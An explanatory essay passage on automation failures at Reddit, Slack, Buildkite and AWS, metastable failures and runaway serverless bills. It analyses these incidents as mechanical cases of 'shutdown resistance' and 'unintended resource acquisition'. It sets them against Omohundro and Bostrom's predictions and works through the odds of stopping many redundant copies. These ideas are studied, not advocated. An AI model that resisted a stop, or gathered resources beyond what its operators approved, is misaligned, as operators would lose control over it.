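Reddit had the same problem without Kubernetes. The site rented its servers from AWS, and an autoscaler changed their number as traffic rose and fell, with night traffic at about half the daytime level. In *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, a conference talk published in December 2017, the company's infrastructure lead, Neil Williams, explained that each server ran a small program that registered it in ZooKeeper, a shared store that programs on different machines use to coordinate. The autoscaler used this to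 check on the servers. It also replaced failed cache servers, which hold frequently needed data in memory, but did not vary their number.

In the summer of 2016 Reddit was finishing a move to a newer kind of private network at AWS. The last component to move was the ZooKeeper cluster that the autoscaler used. Staff planned the following steps:

1. Start a new ZooKeeper cluster in the new network.
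2. Stop the autoscaler so that it could not interfere.
3. Make each server register with the new cluster instead of the old one.
4. Connect the autoscaler to the new cluster and start it again.

On August 11, Reddit staff were about a third of the way through the third step when about a third of their servers shut down. Puppet, a program that keeps computers matched to a stored configuration, ran every half hour on the autoscaler's machine and had turned the autoscaler back on. The autoscaler was still reading the old ZooKeeper cluster, which no longer listed the servers that staff had already moved, so it classed those servers as unhealthy and terminated them. According to Reddit's public explanation, quoted in *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, this took 16 seconds.

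Some accounts differ from this one. The Register reported that Reddit had turned off ZooKeeper and that the package management system had switched it back on, but staff had stopped the autoscaler, not ZooKeeper. O'Reilly's *Governor*, an excerpt from the book *Release It!*, reports that the autoscaler terminated nearly every machine. Williams's figure of a third is more credible, because he led the team and the figure matches the share of servers that staff had moved. If Puppet had run later in the migration, the autoscaler would probably have terminated more servers.

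The stop could have lasted at most half an hour, because Puppet would reverse it at the next run. According to *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, Puppet reversed the change because it detected that someone had made it manually. Changes were supposed to come only from the stored configuration, so Puppet could not distinguish a deliberate human decision from an accidental alteration. Reddit's staff had stopped the autoscaler without changing that configuration, much as a Kubernetes user might delete a ReplicaSet and leave its Deployment in place.

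The autoscaler soon started new servers to replace the ones it had terminated. Those that ran the website's code could begin work at once, but the new cache servers were empty. Requests that the caches would normally have answered went to the databases, which could not handle them. O'Reilly's *Force Multiplier*, from the same book, reports that the site was completely unavailable for about 90 minutes and degraded for another 90.

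This was shutdown resistance by the definition based on authority, because staff were entitled to stop the autoscaler and software reversed the stop. But the autoscaler played no part in its own restart. Puppet restarted it as it would have restarted any other program on its list, and had no information about the migration or what the autoscaler would do next. An agent that wanted to keep Reddit online and understood the plan would have left the autoscaler off until the fourth step. Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to resist shutdown because continued operation helps them achieve their goals. At Reddit, continued operation destroyed capacity the autoscaler was meant to maintain, and the site ended up with no more servers than before. A program's return after a stop is therefore weak evidence that returning serves any purpose of the program's own.

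### What Reddit changed

Williams concluded that a program that can terminate servers should first count how many it is about to terminate and stop if they are a large share of the total. This limit matters most when automation acts fast, because no operator could have understood the problem and intervened within 16 seconds. Reddit was building a new autoscaler with such a limit, and with health checks that tested whether the service on a machine was working instead of relying only on a registration program. Williams also recommended peer-reviewed checklists for migrations and treating servers separately if their contents take time to rebuild.

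Earlier that year, Reddit had needed to limit another repair mechanism. During a major news event, staff moved the comments on one very busy discussion into a separate processing queue. Some earlier comments were still waiting in the old queue, so replies arrived before the comments they answered. The site detected the inconsistency, and page views then generated repair requests, which quickly filled the memory of the system that handled all such queues. Staff had to restart that system, which lost the waiting messages. Nobody had decided to give the repair mechanism that memory, and Reddit responded by introducing quotas for each queue.

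Most of these measures would reduce the damage from an autoscaler that restarts at the wrong time, but would not keep it off. As a simple second safeguard to keep it off, Williams suggested putting an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script. Puppet could still have started the script every half hour, but the script would have exited each time before terminating anything. This would have worked only if Puppet's stored configuration did not include the script's original text. Otherwise, Puppet would have removed the exit command too, and staff would have had to record the stop in Puppet's configuration.

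## Autoscaling and the 2021 Slack outage

Reddit's autoscaler caused damage after software turned it back on, but an autoscaler can also go wrong while running as its owners configured it. It uses one or two measurements to set how many machines a service has, and these can stop reflecting what the service needs. This happened at the workplace messaging company Slack during an outage on January 4, 2021. Slack's automation tried to add 1,200 servers in 14 minutes, and most of the servers it created could not do any work.

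### How an autoscaler chooses a number

A ReplicaSet controller works toward a number that comes from elsewhere. The Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, a part of Kubernetes, can supply that number. Every 15 seconds by default, it measures something about a service's Pods, such as their average processor use, and calculates how many replicas there should be. It then changes the count in the Deployment. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the rule, in which the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number:

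desired replicas = ⌈current replicas × measured value ÷ target value⌉

Suppose four web servers are running at 90% load and the target is 60%. The rule gives 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6, so the autoscaler adds two servers. The total load of 4 × 90 = 360 points, shared evenly among six servers, puts each at 60%. The next calculation gives 6 × 60 ÷ 60 = 6, so the autoscaler adds no more. By default, it also does nothing while the measurement is within 10% of the target, here between 54% and 66%.

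The rule works well when replicas share a fixed amount of work. If *n* replicas share a total load *L*, each carries *L*/*n*. With a target of *t* per replica, the rule gives *n* × (*L*/*n*) ÷ *t* = *L*/*t* replicas. The current number of replicas cancels out, so one calculation gives the right size from any starting point. AWS's *Dynamic scaling for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* recommends choosing a measurement that halves when the number of instances doubles.

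### When more replicas do not help

If the measurement stays at 90% however many replicas there are, because the bottleneck is elsewhere, the rule multiplies the count by 1.5 each time without checking whether earlier additions helped. Four replicas become 6, then 9, 14, 21, 32, 48 and so on, up to the maximum the service's owner configured. Without a maximum, the tenth calculation would give 243.

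Google's *Managing Load*, a chapter of the company's workbook for engineers who run large services, describes two ways this can happen. In one, a new version of a program has a bug that uses processor time without doing any work. Each new copy has the same bug and is just as busy, so the autoscaler keeps adding copies until it has used the service's whole quota, the amount of computing its owner is allowed. In the other, something the program depends on, such as a database, is failing. Requests get stuck and tie up the servers. The autoscaler adds servers, which send more requests to the failing database and may prevent it from recovering.

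Many faults would fall between these extremes. Suppose the four web servers were running at 60% when a bug added 30 points to each, raising them to 90%. The autoscaler increases the count to six. The useful work, 240 points in total, now takes 40 points per server, but the bug still takes 30, so they run at 70%. The autoscaler adds a seventh server and the average falls to about 64%. That is within the permitted 10% of the target, so growth stops with three extra servers running. If the bug alone used 70 points of every server, though, the average could never fall to 66%, and the autoscaler would keep adding servers until it reached the maximum.

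For this reason, AWS's *Target tracking scaling policies for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* (2025) tells customers which measurements to avoid. It rules out the total number of incoming requests, because adding servers does not change how many requests users send, and response time and queue length, because they may not change in proportion to the number of servers. The number of queued messages per server can work.

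An autoscaler stops adding replicas once it meets its target, unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, which keeps using resources after meeting its own. An autoscaler adds replicas needlessly only when more replicas cannot meet its target.

Measurements can also stay unchanged because the new replicas haven't started. When scaling on processor use, Kubernetes guards against this by counting Pods that are not yet ready as idle. After requesting two more web servers, it divides the load of 360 percentage points by six instead of four, gets 60%, and adds no more servers for now.

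Such safeguards don't cover every case. On August 25, 2026, the software-testing company Buildkite had an outage that began with a delay of this kind. *Thoughts on the Buildkite Aug 25 incident* (2026), a post on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, quotes and explains the company's report. At 22:44 UTC, deploying a new program version used up the spare capacity on Buildkite's machines. Some background workers were scaling up at the same time, but their new Pods had to wait while the cluster obtained more machines. The measurement that had triggered the scaling did not change during the wait, so the workers' services requested still more Pods.

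When the machines arrived, so many Pods started at once that they overwhelmed the internal directory that Buildkite's programs use to find one another. The directory had a fixed size and no autoscaler. Failures spread to all customers. Staff paused releases and enlarged the directory, and service fully recovered at 23:16.

Buildkite capped the number of these workers, but the cap was higher than usual. The company had earlier split one pool of workers into two and given each the old pool's maximum so that neither would run short, intending to lower both limits later. Because the cap was only a placeholder, any workers beyond what the pool could use are a fairly clear case of unintended resource acquisition.

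### Fast growth and slow shrinking

Autoscalers usually add capacity more readily than they remove it. By default, Kubernetes adds replicas without a waiting period. Every 15 seconds it can double their number or add four, whichever is more, so four replicas can become 64 within a minute if the measured load is high enough. When it removes replicas, it goes no lower than the highest number it calculated was needed in the last five minutes. That period covers about 20 calculations, and a single high one keeps the extra replicas for another five minutes. After that, Kubernetes can drop straight to the configured minimum.

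AWS builds in a similar bias. According to AWS's *How target tracking scaling for Application Auto Scaling works*, the autoscaler adds capacity in proportion to the load as fast as it can, but usually starts removing it only when the measurement is more than 10% below the target. For many services, it waits 300 seconds by default after each change. It ends that wait early if more capacity is needed, but not if demand falls. On DynamoDB, a database service, it starts to add capacity after two consecutive minutes above the target, but removes it only after 15 consecutive readings below.

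Autoscalers also tend to favor growth when different measurements point to different sizes. An AWS customer can give a service several scaling policies, each with its own measurement. The service grows if any one policy requires growth but shrinks only if all of them allow shrinking. Kubernetes calculates a size for each measurement and uses the largest. If it can't read one of the measurements, it won't shrink the service based on the others, though it may still enlarge it. On its container service, AWS also suspends shrinking while a customer releases a new program version but lets growth continue, according to *Use a target metric to scale Amazon ECS services*.

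AWS gives availability as the reason for this bias. Google makes the same argument in more detail, saying that a service that fails to grow in time may become overloaded and drop users' requests, so adding capacity is more important and less risky than removing it. New servers also take time to start, so a service that removes servers too early may need them again before replacements are ready. Keeping a few surplus servers for five minutes, by comparison, costs little.

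The argument is sound for short-lived errors. A false high reading can add servers within seconds, while a false low reading that lasts less than five minutes has no effect under Kubernetes' default settings. Many small errors will therefore leave a service with somewhat too much capacity more often than too little, which is what its owners want. But the surplus remains for as long as a false high reading lasts. Adding servers is also not always less risky than removing them, as Buildkite found when its new Pods overwhelmed the directory.

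### The morning of January 4, 2021

The Slack outage began because an autoscaler was too slow. January 4 was the first working Monday of the year, and Slack's traffic jumped overnight from its lowest level of the year to one of its highest. Users' apps also downloaded more data than usual because their stored copies were out of date. Slack said on its engineering blog that its own servers had always coped with this jump. But its private networks at AWS were linked by hubs called Transit Gateways, which AWS manages and is supposed to enlarge automatically. One became overloaded and began to drop data.

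The trouble started around 6:00 a.m. Pacific time. Slack's monitoring dashboards soon failed too, because they reached their database through the same hubs. At 6:57, 99% of messages were still getting through, compared with more than 99.999% on a normal day. Slack always has a small peak in traffic on the hour, when reminders and other automatic messages go out. The 7:00 peak pushed its web servers past their limit, and Slack became unavailable.

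Slack's autoscaler measured processor use and the share of worker threads that were busy. A worker thread handles one request at a time, so while it waits for a database to reply, it can't take another request, even though it uses almost no processor time. Because the network was dropping data, threads spent much longer waiting. According to the root-cause report that Slack (2021) completed ten days later, slow requests were only 1% of the total but occupied about 40% of server time.

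Processor use therefore fell even though the servers were struggling, and the autoscaler began removing them. Several engineers had no dashboards, so they had logged in to individual servers to investigate, and they lost their connections when the automation shut those servers down. The engineers turned off automatic downscaling. Meanwhile, servers that couldn't reach backend systems were failing health checks, and other automation tried to replace them. The new servers were likely to have the same trouble because the fault was in the network.

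As the network got worse, the share of busy threads rose, and the autoscaler switched from removing servers to adding them. Surfing Complexity's *Slack's Jan 2021 outage* compares scaling on this second measurement to what Netflix engineers call a "hammer rule", which adds capacity rapidly in an emergency. Between 7:01 and 7:15, Slack's automation tried to add 1,200 servers, or about 86 a minute.

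At Slack, a program called provision-service had to configure each rented server before it could do useful work. The program had never handled so many servers at once, and it had to work over the same failing network. It kept a file open for every server it was preparing, and it reached the Linux operating system's limit on open files. It also exceeded an AWS quota, which the root-cause report describes as a limit on the rate of requests to AWS. Preparing a server took longer and longer, until the attempts reached a 30-minute time limit and failed.

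Slack now had many servers that handled no requests but still counted toward the maximum size of the group. Slack had set that maximum at a multiple of the number it needed for peak traffic, but the broken servers filled the group. Some engineers had to remove them while others searched for the cause. Slack could not start new servers for its dashboards, because starting them also depended on provision-service.

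Engineers found the open-file problem around 8:05 and raised the limit at 8:13. Working servers then began to join the group. By 9:15 most customers could use Slack again, though slowly. Errors continued until 10:40, when AWS finished enlarging the network by hand.

### Measurement and need

Processor use at Slack fell that morning because work was stuck, just when the service most needed its servers. Low processor use normally means there is little work to do, and the autoscaler could not distinguish the two situations from processor use alone.

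The share of busy threads was a better guide to how many servers Slack needed. Slack later wrote that it needed more servers than usual that morning because each request took longer over the damaged network, and the service recovered as working servers joined. The autoscaling rule was therefore responding to a real need, but the number of servers it tried to add no longer matched that need. A server that provision-service had not finished preparing could not take requests from the others, so the share of busy threads could stay high however many such servers Slack had.

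This was a borderline case of unintended resource acquisition. Slack's staff had approved the group's maximum size, and the automation never exceeded it. But they had approved it as spare capacity for heavy traffic, and nobody decided to fill it with servers that did nothing. The case also fits poorly with Omohundro's prediction that systems will gather resources because resources are useful, since these servers were useless to Slack and made the repair harder.

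### What a fixed maximum does

Google recommends that engineers give every autoscaler a minimum and a maximum. On AWS, a group of machines stops growing when it reaches its maximum size, but it can exceed that maximum if the customer counts large machines as several units. In AWS's example, a group with a maximum of 12 units has 10 and needs more, so AWS adds a machine worth six, which takes the group to 16.

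Slack's maximum counted every server, whether or not it worked, so it limited the number of useless servers but then prevented Slack from adding useful ones. A separate limit on how many servers could be in preparation at once would have addressed the actual bottleneck, if that limit was low enough for provision-service to handle.

Broken servers can also distort the measurement. Google warns that autoscalers normally average over all instances, including those that aren't serving anyone. If three servers run at 100% and three broken ones are at 0%, the average is 50%. An autoscaler with a target of 60% will add no servers, although every working server is overloaded. So the same fault can cause too much growth or too little, depending on what the autoscaler measures. Google suggests using measurements from the load balancer, the system that distributes requests among servers, because these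 measurements leave out unhealthy machines.

A maximum also gives people a chance to decide whether a service should grow further. *HPAScaleCapability*, an engineering guide from the software hosting company GitLab, covers an alert that fires when a service passes 95% of its maximum number of replicas. Once the service reaches the maximum, the autoscaler adds no more replicas until someone raises the limit or the load falls. In these cases, people raised the limits. The autoscalers had no means of doing so and made no attempt to.

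Much of the follow-up work after the Slack outage made it easier for the company to add a thousand servers at once. Slack raised the open-file limit, AWS raised its limit on requests, and Slack planned to add capacity to provision-service so that it could prepare servers faster. These were sensible repairs, and Slack also promised to review how fast its autoscaler adds servers and what it measures.

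Google also recommends a simple, well-documented switch for turning autoscaling off. Slack's staff had a switch for turning off downscaling, and it worked. Kubernetes has a built-in switch for whole services. If someone sets a Deployment's count to zero while the autoscaler's minimum is above zero, the autoscaler stops adjusting that service until a person raises the count or changes the minimum. Engineers can therefore still stop an autoscaled service without deleting it. Only a count of zero has this effect. If the minimum is three and an engineer reduces the count to one, the autoscaler will raise it to three again.

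The maximum helped in a second Buildkite outage, on September 9, 2026. Buildkite (2026) reported that many of its services shared a Redis cluster, a group of machines that holds data in memory, and that each machine accepted at most 65,000 connections. At 18:43 UTC a burst of connection failures slowed requests, and the autoscaler responded by doubling the number of Pods within a minute. Every new Pod opened its own connections to Redis, which brought several Redis machines to their connection limit. This slowed requests further, and the autoscaler added more Pods.

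Here each addition of Pods made the measurement worse, rather than leaving it unchanged as in the simple runaway case. Growth ended at 18:50, when the service reached its maximum number of Pods, about five times as many as before. With no more Pods arriving, the autoscaler could start removing them, and the errors had stopped by 19:10. But Redis was still under strain, and when a routine release added some temporary Pods at 20:02, the loop began again and lasted until 20:28.

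Slack's maximum had blocked recovery by keeping working servers from being added, while Buildkite's allowed recovery because its Pods were working but too numerous. A fixed maximum can't suit both situations, and Buildkite afterward also changed how its autoscaler grows. It raised the level of use at which the autoscaler adds Pods and lengthened the time the need must last before it adds them. Both changes slow growth, so Buildkite gave up some protection against sudden demand to reduce the risk of another runaway.

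## Redundancy and failover in the October 2025 AWS outage

Slack and Buildkite added copies of their programs in response to load. Redundant copies run regardless of load, and they can make a service harder to stop.

### The arithmetic of copies

If three copies of a program are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, meaning one copy's failure makes another's no more likely, the chance that all three are down at once is 0.01³, or one in a million.

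Suppose someone wants to stop 100 independent copies, and a stop command reaches each one with probability 0.99. The chance that it reaches all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. On average only one copy keeps running, but 63% of attempts leave at least one running.

How much this matters depends on whether a surviving copy can start others. If it can't, a second round of commands raises the chance of stopping every copy to about 99%. If any survivor can recreate the other 99 before the second attempt, the command has to reach all 100 copies again, and the chance of success within two attempts is only about 60%. To succeed 99% of the time in a single attempt, the command would have to reach each copy with probability 0.9999.

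A single shared switch removes the problem. If all the copies run only while one record allows it, and changing that record works 99% of the time, then stopping them all works 99% of the time, however many there are. A Kubernetes Deployment is such a switch. But an accident can also flip a shared switch, and then extra copies give no protection. This happened to DynamoDB, the AWS database service, in October 2025, when the shared switch was a single address record.

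### An empty address record

The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 in AWS's Northern Virginia region and lasted more than 14 hours. The messaging app Signal stopped working and thousands of websites and apps went down, as Gergely recounts in *What caused the large AWS outage?*

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the software that maintains DynamoDB's records in DNS, the system that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and their capacity keeps changing, so AWS automated updates to the records. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Programs called Enactors then copy the plan into Route 53, AWS's DNS service.

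AWS runs three Enactors in separate parts of the region, and each can do the whole job. All three work all the time, so if one fails, the others continue without a failover.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, described the fault in a conference talk, which Kazuya published as a transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors take turns by means of a lock on each address. An Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again, with growing delays. Normally each of them loses about equally often, but that night one lost several times in a row and fell far behind. The record then became empty in four steps:

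1. Before starting, the slow Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It did not check again.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the newest one to every address.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran its usual cleanup, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the plan that was now in force, and every machine address in the record disappeared with it.

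Programs that looked up DynamoDB's name now got an empty answer, so they could not open new connections. An Enactor would normally have corrected the record with the next plan, but none of the three could. Each update also changes a second record, which lets operators return to the previously active plan. Route 53 accepts both changes or neither. Because the active plan no longer existed, the code tried to point the second record at nothing, and the whole update failed.

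The three Enactors protected DynamoDB against the loss of a machine or a data center. But they ran the same code on the same damaged record, so all three got stuck, much as Gray's two processors running in lockstep hit the same bug. Engineers identified the DNS fault by 12:38 a.m., but many of their repair tools relied on a working Enactor. They restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m.

Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five reliability features that contributed to the outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the cleanup, the all-or-nothing update and the rollback record. AWS engineers later built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design did not have the fault. Small changes over the years had introduced it, so even a perfect review of the original design would have missed it.

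### Recovery work that blocked recovery

EC2, the AWS service that rents out instances, still had problems after DynamoDB recovered. Instances that were already running stayed healthy. To start a new instance on a physical server, EC2 needs a lease on that server, which its server manager keeps by checking the server every few minutes. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, so they failed for more than two and a half hours, and leases expired.

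At 2:25 a.m. the manager began to renew leases across the whole region, but it had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and it queued further attempts to replace them. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they throttled incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager, which emptied the queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28.

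Candea and Fox had recommended leases because they free a resource automatically if its user hangs. In this outage, the program that renewed the leases had stopped working, so healthy servers became unavailable, and the manager then had to renew all their leases at once.

New instances could now start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. AWS's load balancers rely on a separate health-check system, which was putting new instances into service before those settings arrived. As a result, some checks failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The system removed capacity when a check failed and returned it when a later check succeeded. This repeated switching overloaded the health-check system, which delayed more checks and triggered automatic failover from one zone (a group of data centers) to the others.

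Failover takes the failed zone's capacity out of service and shifts its work to the remaining zones. If three equal zones each run at 60% of capacity, losing one raises the other two to 90%. Losing a second would raise the load on the last to 180% of its capacity. In Northern Virginia, some customers' applications had too little capacity left after the failovers, and their users got connection errors.

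Two other AWS services had trouble with automatic replacement. Failed load-balancer checks triggered the termination of instances behind Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, while EC2 was still having difficulty launching new ones. Redshift, a data analysis service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. The replacements could not start, and the unfinished procedure made the affected databases unavailable.

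### What the engineers turned off

Much of the recovery involved slowing or stopping automation. The table combines the times AWS published with those in Howard's talk. All times are Pacific and on October 20 unless the table gives another date.

| Automation | What engineers did | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| EC2's server manager | Throttled incoming work and restarted selected machines from 4:14 a.m. | Leases complete at 5:28 a.m.; EC2 fully normal at 1:50 p.m. |
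| DynamoDB's Planner and Enactors | Disabled them in every region by 5:38 a.m. | Running again everywhere by October 28 |
| Redshift's machine replacement | Stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m. | Databases available by 4:05 a.m. on October 21 |
| Lambda's background work | Throttled it after 7:04 a.m. to favor requests that needed an immediate answer | Backlogs cleared by 2:15 p.m. |
| Load-balancer failover | Disabled it at 9:36 a.m. | On again at 2:09 p.m. |

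The load-balancer failover system had been removing machines that worked. Turning it off that morning brought all the healthy capacity back and ended the connection errors.

AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors as a precaution, because engineers knew the same fault could occur in any region but did not yet know exactly how it arose. Howard said the team had known it could pause this system and "freeze the world in place". The existing DNS records stayed in force, so customers could still reach DynamoDB. The automation could not add capacity during the pause, but AWS plans DynamoDB's capacity weeks or months ahead. Although AWS had to disable the system in every region, redundancy did not prevent it from doing so.

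AWS fixed the fault before turning the automation back on. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during failover, similar to the limit Williams recommended after Reddit's autoscaler terminated a third of the site's servers. AWS will also slow incoming work at EC2 based on the length of the waiting queue, and it is adding tests of the server manager's recovery procedure.

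### Metastable failure

The collapse of EC2's server manager continued for three hours after DynamoDB recovered. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern metastable failure, in which a temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because specialists in control systems and health care already knew such problems well.

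The best-known kind of metastable failure is the retry storm. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could answer 10 requests a second and normally received five. Clients waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. The load was raised to 15 requests a second for 10 minutes, then returned to five. The server recovered if it had room for only 35 waiting requests, but with room for 150 it still had not recovered when the simulation ended 30 minutes later.

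A full queue of 150 requests takes about 15 seconds to clear, so clients give up before the server reaches their requests, and the server spends its time on answers nobody is waiting for. Each original request can turn into six, so five requests a second can become 30, three times what the server can handle. A full queue of 35 clears in about 3.5 seconds, within the clients' time limit. A longer queue lets a server turn away fewer requests during a short surge, but here it kept the server overloaded indefinitely after a ten-minute surge.

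Huang, Magnusson and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) to find out how common metastable failures are. They looked for a temporary trigger, an effect that sustained the failure after the trigger ended, and typical remedies such as load shedding (deliberately refusing or delaying some requests). They found 22 cases at 11 organizations, 21 from the public reports and one from inside Twitter. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable.

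Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs triggered about 45%, and surges in load about 35%. Outages most often lasted four to 10 hours, and the longest lasted more than three days. Engineers shed load in over 55% of cases, but this figure may be too high for metastable failures in general, because the researchers used load shedding as one of the signs of such a failure. The researchers also had to rely on judgment where reports were vague, and minor failures rarely lead to a public report.

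Huang and colleagues give a formula for a load at which a system always recovers once the trigger ends:

safe load < normal capacity ÷ (*w*ₗ × *w*꜀)

Here the feedback can multiply the load by at most *w*ₗ and divide the capacity by at most *w*꜀. If clients retry at most twice, each request can become three, so *w*ₗ is 3. If capacity does not fall, the system is then safe at loads below a third of its normal capacity. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. The server that Isaacs and colleagues simulated, with five retries, would be safe only below about 1.7 requests a second.

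Companies knowingly run above the safe load because staying below it would leave expensive machines idle. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service accept 3,000. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. Reddit had the same problem when its new cache servers started empty.

Metastable failure can take forms other than overload. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, describe an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. The platform used a cluster manager to keep a minimum number of servers active. If a server missed its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke another. After some servers crashed, the rest were so busy that they missed their signals too. Putting a server to sleep took less time than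 waking one, so the manager removed overloaded servers before their replacements were ready. The replacements then became overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

The servers and the manager each responded appropriately to the measurements they had. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that, under their model's assumptions, when parts each tend toward a stable state, a metastable failure among them requires a cycle in which each part can disturb the next. They also designed a manager that delays every sleep command until the pending replacements have woken, and proved that it recovers from such crashes, assuming for simplicity that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. Their manager does not need to detect why signals were missed.

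Current AI agents have trouble diagnosing these failures. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair cloud systems, includes cases in which a hidden resource limit sustains a failure after its trigger is gone. Agents reliably found the trigger but almost never the limit, and none identified how the two interacted. They still occasionally restored the service.

### Resisting recovery and resisting a stop

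The collapse of EC2's server manager is the only failure in the AWS outage that clearly fits the definition of metastable failure. The empty DNS record persisted because the Enactors were stuck, not because a feedback loop kept adding work. The load balancers' health checks did form a loop, but the network delays that triggered it lasted until 10:36 a.m., an hour after engineers turned off failover. Nobody can therefore tell whether the loop would have continued without the delays.

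Aleksey Charapko, a computer scientist who worked on both the 2021 and 2022 papers, said after the outage that many cloud systems "tend to resist recovery after failure", as Payette (2025) reports in *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*. This differs from shutdown resistance, despite the similar wording. During a metastable failure, engineers want the service to run, but it keeps running badly. Stopping parts of it often fixes the problem. AWS restarted machines to clear EC2's queues, and Huang and colleagues found that reboots were a common remedy. A server in a retry storm does little useful work, but the storm doesn't prevent an administrator from switching it off.

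The outage may still have involved some shutdown resistance. EC2 needs a current lease on a physical server before it can change the state of the instances there, and AWS lists shutdowns and reboots as examples of such changes. A customer who tried to shut down an instance after its server's lease had expired may therefore have had to wait. AWS reported failed launches but did not mention delayed shutdowns. Any such delay to an authorized shutdown would have been caused by the expired lease in EC2's management system, not by the program the customer was trying to stop.

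## Runaway bills and denial-of-wallet attacks

Scaling at Slack and Buildkite stopped at a maximum that staff had set, and both companies noticed the trouble quickly because their services were failing. Other cloud services charge for each use and have very high default limits. A runaway program on one of these can work without errors while its costs climb, so its owner may not notice until the bill arrives.

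### Paying for each run

On a "serverless" platform such as AWS Lambda, the provider manages the servers. The customer uploads a short program, called a function, and chooses which events should run it, such as a web request or a new file. As Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) explain in *Denial of Wallet*, the platform runs the function in a container, which it creates for that request or reuses from an earlier one. It charges for the time the function runs, not the time the underlying machine is on, so the bill rises with both the number of runs and their length.

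Suppose a company rents one server that can answer 10 requests a second, and 1,000 a second arrive. About 990 requests wait or fail each second and users complain, but the rent stays the same. If the company uses a serverless function instead, the platform starts more containers and answers all 1,000, so the company pays 100 times as much as it would for 10 and gets no complaints from users.

### A $72,000 test

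The startup Milkie Way nearly went bankrupt this way in March 2020, as its founder recounts in *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*. The company was testing a program that collected information from web pages and stored it in Google's Firebase database. The program ran on Cloud Run, a Google service that adds and removes replicas as requests rise and fall. The founder set a budget of $7 and left Firebase on its free plan.

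An earlier version kept hitting a time limit of about nine minutes because one run worked through many pages. In the new version, each request covered one page, and the program sent Cloud Run a new request for every link it found there. The program had no rule for stopping and didn't check whether it had already read a page, so two pages that linked to each other could keep it going forever.

The number of requests multiplied too. If every page had ten links, the fifth round would bring 100,000 requests. Cloud Run's default settings allowed 1,000 replicas to handle 80 requests each, or 80,000 at once.

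The team tried the program, saw its logs stop and assumed it had finished, but it was still running in the background. The next day, the founder found several emails from Google. Firebase had moved to a paid plan automatically, spending had passed the budget, and a charge had failed on a bank card with a $100 limit. The billing page showed about $5,000, then $15,000 five minutes later, and stopped at just under $72,000 after two hours. The two hours in the title refer to how long the displayed bill took to climb. The replicas had run for a total of 16,022 hours within 24 hours, an average of about 668 at once.

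The replicas cost little. The program read from the database 116 billion times, and at $0.06 per 100,000 reads that came to $69,600, or 97% of the bill. The founder calculated that limiting the program to two replicas would have made the bill 500 times smaller. That would still have been $144, about 20 times the budget.

The team shut down the services and turned off billing. Google suspended all the company's projects because they shared one card, and later forgave the bill.

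This is a clearer case of unintended resource acquisition than Slack's, where staff had approved the maximum number of servers. Nobody at Milkie Way had chosen 1,000 replicas or knew that the program was still running. Adding replicas also could not meet any target, because Cloud Run added them in response to requests and the replicas then sent more requests.

### Functions that trigger themselves

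Milkie Way's program was supposed to call itself, but programmers also create such loops by accident. Suppose a function is meant to read messages from one queue and write its results to another. If the programmer enters the same queue for both, each result starts another run, which writes another result. No run fails, so nothing ends the loop. In Good Tech Things' *The cloud billing risk that scares me most as a developer*, a developer at Google Cloud called runaway functions and their huge bills "distressingly common" on all the clouds.

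A loop can cause an outage as well as a bill. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* warns that one loop can use up all the simultaneous runs a customer's account allows, leaving none for the customer's other functions.

AWS (2023) introduced automatic loop detection that July. Each event carries a count of the runs in its chain so far, and the function passes the count on when it writes a new event. After about 16 runs, Lambda blocks the next one. Unlike Erlang's restart limit, which counts only recent restarts, this count has no time window, so it catches slow loops as well as fast ones. Detection is on by default, but customers who build loops deliberately can turn it off. AWS (2026) extended it to all its commercial regions in August.

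According to AWS, the detection covers loops through several queue, notification and storage services, but not through the DynamoDB database. It also limits the length of a chain, not the total number of runs. If a function writes two messages each time, and each message carries its own count, the function can run 65,535 times before every branch reaches the limit of 16. With ten new messages from every run, as in the example of pages with ten links, the sixteenth round alone would contain 10¹⁵ runs.

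The email about a stopped loop can take three and a half hours to reach the customer. AWS advises customers who want to stop a function by hand to set its number of simultaneous runs to zero. This stops the function without deleting it, as setting the replica count to zero does for a Kubernetes Deployment.

### Attacks on the bill

An outsider can also cause such a bill on purpose. Kelly and colleagues define a denial-of-wallet attack as the intentional, mass and continual triggering of serverless functions, which exhausts the victim's money. The name comes from "denial of service", an attack that sends a service so many requests that it stops working.

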